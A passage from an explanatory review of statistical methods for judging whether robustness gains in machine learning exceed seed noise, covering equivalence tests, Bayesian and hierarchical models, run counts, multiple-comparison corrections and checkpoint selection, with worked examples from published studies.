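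The result can depend heavily on the width of the region. In the running example with a flat prior, the probability of equivalence is 21 per cent for a region of ±1 point, 49 per cent for ±2 and 77 per cent for ±3. A researcher who picks the width after seeing the scores can therefore strongly influence the answer. It is better to set the width beforehand and base it on a practical decision. In a comparison of two ways to train networks that detect unfamiliar images, Knopov and Shvai judged that a gain below 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale wouldn't justify the extra complexity of the newer method. They acknowledge that they set this margin during the analysis rather than beforehand.

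### Several data sets at once

Benavoli and colleagues' test for a single data set, the Bayesian correlated t-test, is designed for cross-validation and gives wrong answers for seeds. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts and trains ten times, each time holding out a different part for testing. Any two of the training sets overlap, so the results are correlated. The test allows for this by setting the variance of the mean difference to

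(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)) s²,

where n is the number of differences, s is their standard deviation and ρ is the correlation. Nobody can estimate ρ without bias from the fold results, so the test sets it to the share of the data in each test part, which is 0.1 for ten folds.

For a claim about one fixed training set, runs with separate seeds are independent, so ρ should be 0. Using 0.1 would make the standard error 25 per cent too large with five pairs of runs and 2.6 times its correct value with 50, because the term containing ρ doesn't shrink as n grows. The opposite mistake is to treat correlated results as independent. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, point out that Kruschke's test assumes independent observations and therefore doesn't suit cross-validation folds.

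Their own model covers many data sets at once. It assumes that the true difference on data set i, δᵢ, comes from a common distribution:

δᵢ ~ t(δ₀, σ₀, ν).

Here δ₀ is the average difference over all data sets of this kind, σ₀ describes how much the difference varies between data sets, and ν again controls how heavy the tails are. The results observed on data set i vary around δᵢ with a standard deviation specific to that data set. All the unknowns have broad priors, and the model estimates them together.

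Estimating them together pulls each data set's result towards the average. In a simplified version with normal distributions, the estimate for data set i is

w x̄ᵢ + (1 − w) x̄, with w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₙ²),

where x̄ᵢ is the observed mean difference on that data set, x̄ is the average over data sets, and σₙ is the standard error of x̄ᵢ. Suppose a method gains 4 points on one shifted test set and 2 on average, the standard error is 1.29 as in the running example, and σ₀ is 1 point. Then w is 0.38 and the estimate falls from 4 points to 2.8. In simulations by Corani and colleagues, the typical error of the unadjusted estimates was 1.9 points, while the shrunken ones were off by 1.3 points with five data sets and 1.1 with fifty.

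They also simulated pairs of classifiers with no average difference. With 50 data sets, the hierarchical model classified about 70 per cent of the pairs as practically equivalent and none as practically different. When the true average difference was half a point, inside the region of practical equivalence, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test was significant in about a quarter of the simulations. The hierarchical model classified about 40 per cent as practically equivalent and none as different. It was less likely than the signed-rank test to detect real differences just outside the region, but the two had similar power once the difference exceeded 2 points.

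A verdict of "equivalent" from this model means that it gives a 95 per cent probability that equivalence is the most likely of the three outcomes on the next data set. The difference can still matter on some data sets. In the first simulation, one data set in five had a true difference of more than a point, so somebody who deploys a network under one particular shift might well see a difference that large.

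Robustness benchmarks also rarely have 50 shifted test sets. With four or five, the data give little information about σ₀, so the priors matter more. A researcher would need to replace the cross-validation part of the model with one for independent runs, and to allow for correlated scores if the same networks are tested on every shift.

Wainer's Bradley–Terry model uses less information and fewer assumptions. It borrows a method for ranking players in tournaments. Each algorithm i has an ability wᵢ, and the probability that it beats algorithm j on a data set is

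P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

The model takes a table of wins as input, so it can combine measures with different scales and handle missing results. Wainer calls two algorithms equivalent if the probability that one beats the other is between 0.45 and 0.55, but admits that these limits are somewhat arbitrary.

Each win or loss contains little information, so establishing equivalence from win counts takes many comparisons. In Wainer's example with 20 data sets, two gradient-boosting programs split their contests almost evenly, but the probability that they were equivalent was only 49 per cent. If only direct contests counted, it would take roughly 380 evenly split ones to raise this to 95 per cent. The model also ignores the size of each win, as does the probability of outperforming. Wainer's remedy is to count a difference as a tie when it is small relative to the variation between folds.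 Applying this rule to seeds is risky, because two methods whose results both vary a lot between seeds would tie even when their means differ by a worthwhile amount.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin m and assumes that the methods differ by at least that much, so a significant result is evidence that they are close. The standard version comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. It consists of two one-sided tests. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error from Welch's test, the two statistics are

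T₋ = (d + m)/SE and T₊ = (d − m)/SE.

A large positive T₋ is evidence that the true difference is above −m, and a large negative T₊ is evidence that it is below m. The researcher claims equivalence only if both tests are significant, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two.

In the running example with a 1-point margin, T₋ is 3.0/1.29 = 2.33, which gives p ≈ 0.025, and T₊ is 1.0/1.29 = 0.78, which gives p ≈ 0.77. The overall p-value is 0.77, so the ten runs provide no evidence of equivalence.

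A simpler way to do the same test is to compute the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference. The methods are equivalent at the 5 per cent level exactly when this interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each one-sided test is run at the 5 per cent level and the true difference can't be both below −m and above m. Here the interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points. Knopov and Shvai recommend printing it beside the margin, so that readers with a different margin can draw their own conclusion.

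Some claims need only one of the two tests. If the new method takes less compute to train, a paper may claim only that the method isn't much less robust than the baseline. The p-value of 0.025 for T₋ supports this claim. If the 1-point margin was chosen beforehand, the paper could report that the new method's mean is no more than a point below the baseline's, even with five runs each.

A claim that two methods are equally robust to each of four corruptions needs four tests. A researcher can run each at the 5 per cent level without correcting for multiple testing, because the claim requires all four to pass. But if each test has 80 per cent power and the results are independent, all four will pass only 41 per cent of the time.

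### How many runs equivalence takes

Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs from the interval form. If the spread is known, the interval lies inside the margins when the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors from both edges. If the methods are truly equal, the observed difference varies around zero and stays within 1.28 standard errors of it 80 per cent of the time. The margin therefore has to be 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors wide on each side. Since the standard error is σ√(2/n), this gives

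n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)² / m²,

where π is the power. The second z-value is for (1 + π)/2 because the observed difference can fall too close to either edge, so each side gets half of the 20 per cent chance of failure. At 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the formula becomes n = 17.1(σ/m)².

With the running example's σ of 2.03 and a margin of 1 point, establishing equivalence takes 71 runs per method, slightly more than the 65 needed to detect a 1-point gain. A 2-point margin needs 18 runs and a half-point margin 284. The equivalence figures assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the new method is truly half a point better, the 1-point margin needs about 205 runs, because the observed difference tends to fall closer to one edge of the equivalence region. With five runs per method, the interval is almost always wider than the whole region, so the chance of establishing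 equivalence is below 1 per cent whatever the true difference.

Knopov and Shvai's comparison of methods for detecting unfamiliar images used only two runs per method, which also left it little chance of establishing equivalence. The equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not establish it (p = 0.33). In simulations matched to the variance of those runs, the test established equivalence only about 3 per cent of the time even when the methods were equal.

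They would have needed 12 runs per method for 80 per cent power, or 42 if the true difference was the 0.0056 they observed. They stress that 12 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because four runs are too few to estimate the variance precisely. The data are compatible with required numbers of runs from 4 into the thousands.

They checked the formula against 270 simulated settings and the 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks. In the simulations, predicted power was within 0.025 of actual power when there were at least five runs per method and predicted power was at least 0.2. The networks were a harder test because they had a long tail of bad seeds. For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gave 12 runs, and samples of that size established equivalence 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 82.6 per cent. With five runs, the formula greatly underestimated power, predicting 12 per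 cent when the actual figure was 38 per cent, because small samples often contained no bad seed and so had an unusually small standard error. With fewer than five runs, it can overestimate or underestimate power, and Knopov and Shvai advise using five runs whenever the formula gives a smaller number.

They also compared real methods. Two popular optimisers, Adam and SGD, differed by 0.02 points over ten matched pairs of the small networks, with a 90 per cent interval of −0.80 to 0.77, so they were equivalent within 1 point. If the experiment had used five of those ten pairs, it would have reached this conclusion only 7 per cent of the time.

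The 25 MultiBERTs models show how much the answer depends on the task. On MNLI, two learning rates for fine-tuning differed by 0.40 points, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.52. That difference is both statistically significant and, by a 1-point margin, too small to matter. On a sentiment task, the interval was 0.67 to 1.01, which extends 0.01 points past the margin, so equivalence was not established. On RTE, a small and unstable task, the two learning rates differed by ten points. Establishing equivalence there would take 636 runs per method with a 1-point margin, and 27 even with a 5-point margin.

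### What an author can write

Each analysis of the ten invented scores supports a different sentence.

| Analysis | Result | What the author can write |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's test | p ≈ 0.16 | We found no significant difference, but the true one could be anywhere from −1.0 to 5.0 points. |
| Two one-sided tests, 1-point margin | p ≈ 0.77 | Our runs do not establish that the methods are within 1 point of each other. |
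| One-sided test against a 1-point loss | p ≈ 0.025 | The new method's mean is no more than 1 point below the baseline's. |
| Posterior, flat prior | 77%, 21%, 2% | If all differences were equally plausible beforehand, the new method is probably better by more than a point. |
| Posterior, sceptical prior | 37%, 61%, 2% | If most new methods change little, a gain above 1 point is possible but less likely than not. |

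A Bayesian analysis estimates how likely the new method is to be worth using, which is what people usually want to know. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a decisive reason to abandon significance tests. The main objection is that a posterior probability doesn't come with a guaranteed error rate. If its assumptions hold, an equivalence test at the 5 per cent level wrongly declares equivalence at most about 5 per cent of the time, whatever the true difference.

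With a flat prior, this objection has little force, because the 77 per cent probability of a gain above 1 point is the same number as the equivalence test's p-value of 0.77, apart from a small difference in the degrees of freedom. Benavoli and colleagues note the same match for their own test and argue that the interpretation differs. Their rule for equivalence is slightly stricter, since it requires the probabilities on both sides of the region to total less than 5 per cent, while the equivalence test requires each to be below 5 per cent. At 71 runs per method the two rules would almost always agree. Kruschke's rule is stricter still and would need about 87 runs per method.

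The identity also undermines one advantage that Benavoli and colleagues claim for the Bayesian analysis, that it doesn't depend on when the researcher intended to stop. Adding runs until a flat-prior probability passes 95 per cent is the same as adding them until a one-sided p-value falls below 0.05, and leads to just as many mistakes.

An informative prior changes the error rates. If the true difference is exactly 1 point and a researcher with the sceptical prior trains 71 runs per method, the posterior will wrongly give equivalence a probability above 0.95 about 8 per cent of the time. A Bayesian can reply that if the prior correctly describes how often new methods make a difference, at least 95 per cent of declarations of equivalence will be right over many comparisons. This different kind of guarantee is arguably more useful, but only for people who accept the prior, and authors have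 an obvious interest in which prior they choose.

An equivalence test seems the better basis for a published claim that two methods are equally robust, because readers only have to agree on the margin. A posterior is more useful to a team that has to choose a method now, with the runs it has. The team can use its own prior and its own judgment of how much each possible mistake would matter, and doesn't need to convince anyone else.

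## Is it better to add runs, test images or data sets?

The best choice depends on the claim. More runs give a better estimate of how well a training method does on one fixed test set. More test images give a better estimate of how it would do on other images from the same source. Only more data sets can show whether its advantage extends to other kinds of shift. Most robustness benchmarks have plenty of images, so it is usually better to use extra compute for more runs. A broad claim about robustness also requires more data sets.

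### Splitting the variance into parts

*Memory or a Clock?*, the October 2026 study of networks with and without memory, measured how much each kind of replication helps. Each network controls an agent that sees only the squares in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a small map. The study trained both kinds of network with the same 30 seeds and tested every run on 64 maps not in the training data. It then repeated the test three times with the same weights. Results can vary between repeats because the agent's actions are partly random.

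Let y be 1 if run s succeeds on map m in repeat r, and 0 if it fails. The study models it as

yₛₘᵣ = μ + aₛ + bₘ + cₛₘ + eₛₘᵣ,

where μ is the average success rate, aₛ is how much better or worse the run is than average, bₘ is how easy the map is for every run, cₛₘ is how well this run happens to suit this map, and eₛₘᵣ is evaluation noise. With S runs, M maps and R tests per map, the variance of a method's mean score is

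σ²(run)/S + σ²(run × map)/(SM) + σ²(noise)/(SMR) + σ²(map)/M.

The last term matters only for claims about new maps. On a fixed set, both methods are tested on the same maps, so the maps' difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

For the network without memory, the four variances were 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911, in the order of the formula. Putting them into the formula gives these standard errors for its mean score, in percentage points:

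| Design | Claim about these maps | Claim about new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 64 maps, one test per map | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Ten times as many runs | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Ten times as many maps | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Ten times as many tests per map | 2.7 | 4.6 |

Ten times as many runs cut the error by two-thirds for a fixed set of maps, but by only about a fifth for new maps.

The network with memory succeeded in 84.0 per cent of episodes and the one without in 58.9 per cent, a gap of 25.1 points (95 per cent interval 20.8 to 29.5). Detecting a true gap of 20 points takes 3 pairs of runs, a gap of 10 points takes 11 pairs, and a gap of 5 points takes 43 pairs. Testing each run three times instead of once lowers the 43 pairs only to 36, because most of the variation between runs came from differences between the trained networks, not from noise in testing.

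Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 pairs if the estimate is only for these 64 maps, and 178 if it is for new maps. It follows that with 64 maps, the margin of error for new maps can't fall below about 4.7 points, however many runs there are. With 128 maps, about 30 pairs would be enough to estimate the gap on new maps to within 5 points.

More tests per run help when the measure is noisy. The study also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no verdict based on its learning curve. Evaluation noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in this verdict, and retesting changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs takes 93 pairs with one test per run, or 46 pairs with three tests per run. An ordinary image classifier has no noise of this kind, because the same network gives the same image the same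 label every time. Accuracy under attack does vary between tests if the attack starts from a random point.

Replication also can't show what causes a gap. In the study, when a memoryless network of the same size received the current time step as an extra input, the network with memory led by only 3.3 points on new maps. The original gap was real, but it came mostly from having the time step as an input.

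### What a larger test set can do

Jordan proves a similar formula for image classifiers. On a test set of n images, the expected variance of the score between runs is

(1 − 1/n) V(true) + (1/n) V(image),

where V(true) is the variance of the networks' true accuracy and V(image) is the average variance of the result on a single image. More images shrink only the second term.

On ordinary ImageNet validation images, ten times as many images would reduce the observed standard deviation between runs from 0.118 points to about 0.05. On ImageNet-Sketch, true accuracy would still vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.257 points, however many images were added. Even with unlimited sketches, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of 0.16 points with five runs per method, and detecting a 0.2-point gain would take about 26 runs per method.

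*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) contains more extreme cases. It reports ten fine-tuning runs of BERT and splits the variance of each score in the same way. The table gives the results as standard deviations in percentage points, so the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total.

| Test set | Across runs | Part that more examples would shrink | Part that would remain |
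|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary sentence pairs | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS, misleading sentence pairs | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress test on numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Adding examples would make MNLI scores noticeably steadier but would barely affect scores on the other two test sets. This is probably because those two were built from templates, so a network that gets one sentence right tends to get similar sentences right too. For one pair of HANS examples, the covariance between correct answers was 0.278, the highest value that ten runs can produce. Five of the ten networks must have got both examples right, and the other five got both wrong.

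Extra images are still worthwhile when the test set is small or the networks are about equally good.

### Whether a gain carries over to a new shift

A method may happen to suit one benchmark. Knopov and Shvai point out that adding runs doesn't shrink this advantage, and the standard deviation across runs doesn't reflect it, because every run of the method shares it. Adding images from the same source averages out the quirks of a particular sample, but it takes several benchmarks to show whether the method just happens to suit that source.

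*BiasBed* (2023) illustrates how much gains vary between data sets. Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues tested methods that discourage image classifiers from relying on texture instead of shape. They ran eight methods, including ERM, ten times each and tested the resulting classifiers on ten data sets. One method, Debiased, trains on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, with labels that mix the two. The table compares it with ERM on the seven data sets that none of the eight methods had imitated in training. The "±" is the standard deviation across runs, and the last column is Welch's t calculated from these figures.

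| Data set | ERM | Debiased | Gain | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (unshifted) | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Silhouette | 47.3 ± 2.4 | 48.7 ± 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Edge (outline drawings) | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 30.8 ± 5.1 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Sketch | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 60.5 ± 1.2 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Cue-Conflict (shape and texture disagree) | 22.2 ± 0.9 | 28.9 ± 1.1 | 6.7 | 15 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 0.7 | 8 |
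| ImageNet-R | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 27.4 ± 0.4 | 4.6 | 26 |

If the gain varies between shifts with a variance of τ², and seed noise on different data sets is uncorrelated, the variance of the average gain over D data sets is

τ²/D + 2σ²/(nD),

with n runs per method and σ² the average variance across runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

The average gain on the six shifted data sets is 4.4 points. If they were a random sample of shifts, the 95 per cent interval for the average gain over all such shifts would be 4.4 ± 3.1. Unlimited runs would narrow it only to ± 2.9, while six more data sets with similar variation would narrow it to about ± 1.9. For a single new shift, the range is from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 12. Even this is optimistic for shifts unrelated to texture, since most of these data sets are about texture and shape.

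### Two tests that disagree

Kalischek and colleagues reported that none of the methods beat ERM significantly on the seven data sets, even though Debiased had a t of 15 on Cue-Conflict, which corresponds to a p-value below one in a billion.

They used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each data set and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It gave p = 0.00045, so at least some methods differed. To find out which, they used the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the smallest significant gap between two average ranks as

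q √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of data sets, and q is 3.031 for eight methods at the 5 per cent level. The gap has to be at least 4.0 ranks with seven data sets and 3.3 with ten. (The formula printed in *BiasBed* appears to swap the two counts, but its p-values fit Demšar's version.)

On the seven data sets, Debiased has an average rank of 2.7 and ERM 5.4. The gap, 2.6 before rounding, is well short of 4.0, and the reported p-value is 0.505. The test uses only the mean of the ten runs, so a thousand runs with the same means would give the same result. The ranks also ignore the size of the gains. On Edge, Debiased would rank one place above the next method whether it led by 0.1 points or 5.

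The two tests therefore support different claims. Welch's test shows that Debiased has a higher mean than ERM on Cue-Conflict. The rank test treats the data sets as the sample, which suits a claim about other data sets. Kalischek and colleagues write that their significance results hold only for the data sets and algorithms they used. For a claim limited in this way, the runs are the right sample, and they show clear gains for Debiased on six of the seven data sets.

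The Nemenyi test is a poor choice even for the broader claim. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that its result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the experiment. In one example, methods A and B each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin, so there is no evidence that either is better. Adding three other methods changes the average ranks to 2 for A and 3.5 for B, which makes the difference between them significant. They also compared the same two classifiers ten times on 54 real data sets, each time alongside a different pair of competitors. The difference was significant in seven of the ten comparisons.

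*BiasBed* has the same problem in reverse. If Kalischek and colleagues had compared only ERM and Debiased, Debiased would have ranked first on all seven data sets. The gap would have been 1 rank, above the threshold of 0.74, so Debiased would have been significantly better with the same scores.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, with a correction for the number of comparisons. One such test is the sign test, which counts wins. If two methods are equally good, one of them wins on all seven data sets with probability 2/2⁷ = 0.016. That is below 0.05 but above 0.007, the threshold after correcting for comparing seven methods with ERM. Debiased also beat ERM on the three remaining data sets, and ten wins out of ten gives p = 0.002, which is below the corrected threshold.

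This p-value assumes that the data sets are independent, but several are variations on the same idea and some closely resemble Debiased's training images. Debiased probably helps with shifts in texture. The evidence that it helps with other kinds of shift is much weaker than a t of 15 suggests, though stronger than p = 0.505 would.

Other methods improve accuracy on some data sets and reduce it on others, so a single overall verdict would hide the trade-off. Training ERM only on images with randomised textures raised accuracy on Edge from 22.6 to 58.4 per cent, but lowered it from 73.8 to 55.9 per cent on ordinary ImageNet and from 2.0 to 0.8 per cent on ImageNet-A. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of this trade-off.

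### Correcting for many methods and many shifts

Comparing seven methods with ERM on seven data sets takes 49 tests. If no method differed from ERM and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 92 per cent.

Colas and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which is known as the Bonferroni correction and lowers the threshold here to about 0.001. All of Debiased's seven gains pass it except the one on Silhouette. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The researcher sorts the m p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. Demšar uses it to compare a decision-tree program with three tuned versions, which gives p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Only the first is below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.017, but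 the second is also significant under Holm's method, which compares it with 0.025.

Correcting for 49 tests roughly doubles the number of runs needed for the same power. The correction reduces power more in small experiments, because the threshold for Welch's t rises from 2.8 to about 8.6 with three runs per method and from 2.3 to 5.0 with five.

It is therefore better to make only the comparisons that the claim requires. Demšar notes that testing every pair wastes power when the question is whether new methods beat a baseline. With eight methods and seven data sets, comparing the other methods only with ERM lowers the required rank gap from 4.0 to 3.5. The *BiasBed* result wouldn't have changed, because its largest gap was 3.1. When every pair must be compared, *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful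 corrections than Nemenyi's.

A researcher who claims a gain on at least one of several distribution shifts needs to correct for multiple tests, because each shift adds another chance of a false positive. A claim about the average over the shifts needs only one test per method. A claim of a gain on every shift, or of equivalence on every shift, needs no correction.

Counting the shifts with a significant gain is a poor summary. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on each of a thousand data sets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though the algorithm is very unlikely to have won every time by luck.

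### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can handle runs, test items and data sets in one analysis. It treats some influences as fixed, such as the choice between two methods, and others as random draws from a larger population, such as test items or seeds. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use such models for significance tests. They fit two models to the same scores:

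Y = β + bₛ + ε and Y = β + βᶜ + bₛ + ε.

Here bₛ is the difficulty of test item s, and βᶜ is the new method's advantage, which is added only to that method's scores. A likelihood ratio test checks whether adding βᶜ improves the fit by more than chance would. The model estimates each item's difficulty, so that difficulty no longer counts as noise.

They applied this to R3F, a fine-tuning method meant to make results more stable, on summarising news articles. The best R3F run beat the best baseline run by 44.72 to 44.15 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. The p-value was below 0.0001, although the standardised effect was only 0.1. When they included all 30 R3F runs, which combined three strengths of regularisation, two kinds of noise and five seeds, R3F's average fell to 41.06 and the baseline was significantly better.

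They also split the variance of R3F's scores. Differences between articles accounted for 56 per cent, the regularisation strength for 15 per cent and the seed for 0.7 per cent. R3F is therefore sensitive to a setting its users must choose. But the strongest of the three regularisation values did worse than the others, and anyone who tuned the method on validation data would probably have avoided it. The reversed result applies to a user who picks one of the three values without tuning.

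The p-values after the reversal are also hard to accept as evidence for any broader claim. The two models have a random effect for each article but none for each run or setting, so they treat thousands of summaries from one network as independent evidence about the method. The reported variances imply that an average over three regularisation strengths has a standard error of 2.9 points from the choice of strengths alone, nearly as large as the 3.1-point gap.

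For a robustness comparison, the statistical model should include a random effect for each run and, if the claim extends to new shifts, one for each combination of method and data set. Including these effects can't make up for having few runs or data sets. Even with 30 seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the run variance of the memoryless network in *Memory or a Clock?* was 0.0012 to 0.0053.

Mixed-effects models can also show which inputs a gain depends on. R3F's advantage came mostly from articles with easy sentences and common words, and these articles made up less than a quarter of the data.

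### Choosing the checkpoint

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can affect accuracy more than the rest of the training method. In *BiasBed*, choosing each run's checkpoint by its score on the test set instead of on ordinary validation data raised ERM's accuracy on Edge from 22.6 to 32.6 per cent. This 10-point increase is larger than Debiased's 8.2-point gain, so ERM would have ranked above Debiased if only ERM's checkpoints had been chosen this way.

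The choice of rule can also change how methods rank, even when all of them follow the same one. On Edge, InfoDrop beat pAdaIN by 2.7 points with the test-set rule and lost by 3.3 points with the validation rule. Accuracy on shifted data fluctuates strongly during training, so picking the highest of many scores inflates the result. Kalischek and colleagues included the test-set rule only to show how misleading it is.

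Choosing a checkpoint by ordinary validation accuracy is fair but may select a poor one. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, accuracy during training on ordinary sentence pairs was only weakly related to accuracy on several of the harder sets. Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy on a separate part of the stress test on numbers raised mean accuracy on that test from 41.1 to 48.2 per cent. Someone who has labelled examples from the shift can do this in practice, but they are then comparing methods that use such examples.

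*WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, has a separate rule for each situation. Its train-domain rule chooses a model by validation scores on the kinds of data used in training. Its test-domain rule may use scores from the shifted data, but only for each run's final checkpoint, so it can't select an earlier checkpoint that happened to score well. Some researchers still report results with access to the shifted data, including *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), which compares the rule to consulting an oracle. If every method gets the same access, the comparison can be fair, but it doesn't show how the methods would do on a shift that nobody anticipated.

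### Should the search for settings be repeated?

A method can also win because its search for good settings was lucky. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. *WOODS* also repeated its search three times, and the paper on gradient matching did so twice. With so few repeats, the usual "±" of one standard error is easy to misread. A 95 per cent interval for a mean of three values extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

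*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) helps to show when repeating the search is worthwhile. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of combinations of algorithm and data set, but the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings. A random search of 20 settings has a 99.7 per cent chance of including at least one from the best quarter, so the scores of the settings chosen by repeated searches should differ about as much as scores from different seeds.

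Suppose that is true, both variances equal v, and a team can train 100 networks per method. It could run one search of 20 settings and train the winner with 80 fresh seeds. The variance of the mean is then v/80 for a claim about those particular settings. For a claim about the method as somebody else would tune it, the variance is slightly more than v, because the result still depends on a single search. If the team instead ran five complete searches and trained each winner once more with a fresh seed, the variance for this second claim would fall to 2v/5, using slightly more compute.

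Those final scores have to come from new runs, because a setting wins a search partly by having a lucky seed. The JumpStart study trains its chosen settings with five seeds. It also takes the setting at the 95th percentile of the search instead of the best one, which makes its choice less dependent on a single lucky run.

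## How often do published robustness gains fall within seed noise?

Nobody seems to have measured how often published robustness gains fall within seed noise, which would require a random sample of robustness papers and an estimate of that noise for each claimed gain. However, several teams have retrained published methods under equal conditions, and anyone can test their reported scores for significance. In domain generalisation, where a network must handle a kind of data absent from its training set, few gains over ERM exceed the noise. In certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove, the large gains exceed the noise but most of the small ones don't.

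The closest available survey covers claims about ordinary performance in medical imaging, not robustness. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) analyses a representative set of papers, over 80 per cent of which claim that their new method outperforms older ones. It estimates the probability that each ranking arose by chance, using the reported results and data on how closely models tend to agree. That probability was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the classification papers and 53 per cent of the segmentation papers. These percentages include claims that are probably right, such as one with a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, so they don't measure how many claims were false.

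### What "within seed noise" should mean

Whether a gain is within seed noise depends on its size relative to the standard error of the difference, though people often call a gain noise because it is smaller than the "±" in the table. A gain is within seed noise if Welch's confidence interval around it includes zero, but it may still be real.

Suppose a method gains 2 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 2. With one run per method, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the gain is very weak evidence of an improvement. With 50 runs per method, the standard error is 0.4 and the gain is five standard errors from zero. Checking whether the gain exceeds one standard deviation gives the same result in both cases because it ignores the number of runs. This check agrees with a t-test only at about nine runs per method. It is far too lenient with three runs, where a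 t-test requires a gain of more than 2.3 standard deviations, and too strict with 50.

### What papers report

Readers can make this calculation only if a paper gives a standard deviation and the number of runs, and for a long time most papers gave neither. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the 194 papers from ICLR 2017, a major machine-learning conference. It found 11 that mentioned any term related to hypothesis testing and 11 that contained the words "confidence interval". Of more than ten papers on one popular reading-comprehension data set, none used either, and most reported only their best model without saying how many experiments they had run. *NIPS* (2018), a systematic review of machine-learning papers, found that none of the papers with confidence intervals explained how they had calculated them or cited a source for the method.

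Reporting has improved in at least one field. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of papers that report standard deviations rose from 36 per cent in 2017 to about 80 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there. A paper counts if it gives standard deviations for more than 30 per cent of its results, so it can count even if most of its results lack them.

The choice of seed can even reverse a conclusion. For one method of training a language model on its own answers, *Phantom Gains* reports between 0.55 and 1.53 problems lost for each one gained, so the result ranges from a net gain to a net loss depending on the seed.

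### Certified robustness: the strongest accusation

Le and Cao claim most directly that published robustness gains are smaller than seed noise. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and ten on photographs of Mars, then counted how many of 100 inputs a verifier could certify for each network when each pixel could change by at most ε.

| Images | ε | Mean certified, per cent | Standard deviation across seeds |
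|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 to 0.0008 (five sizes) | 77.3 down to 48.4 | 4.9 to 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and noted the largest gain in each. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Since all of these gains are below 11.8 and 28.9, they conclude that such results are unconvincing.

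The missing intervals are a serious problem because readers of those 11 papers can't tell whether the gains exceed the noise. But comparing 9.85 with 11.8 and 28.9 doesn't show that the gains fall within the noise.

One difficulty is the choice of ε. The standard deviation of 11.8 points is the largest of six for the Mars images, one for each ε, and five of the 11 published gains exceed all five of the other standard deviations. Le and Cao tested whether the true standard deviation at that ε is above 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, and got p = 0.046. The test does not correct for choosing the most variable of the six ε values. The result was not significant when they tested against 9.85 points (p = 0.17).

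On the digits, the average network certified 82 per cent of inputs at ε = 0.006 but only 22 per cent at 0.008, a drop of about 30 points for each extra 0.001. Small differences between networks therefore produce large differences in score. The standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a spread of only about 0.001 in the perturbation a network can tolerate, or about 14 per cent of its size. The same calculation for the Mars images gives about 15 per cent. Seeds do matter, but the 28.9-point figure is due as much to the steepness of the drop as to differences between the networks.

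Le and Cao also stress that certified robustness on the digits varied hundreds of times more than accuracy did. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy passed 99.4 per cent, which made the accuracies nearly equal by design.

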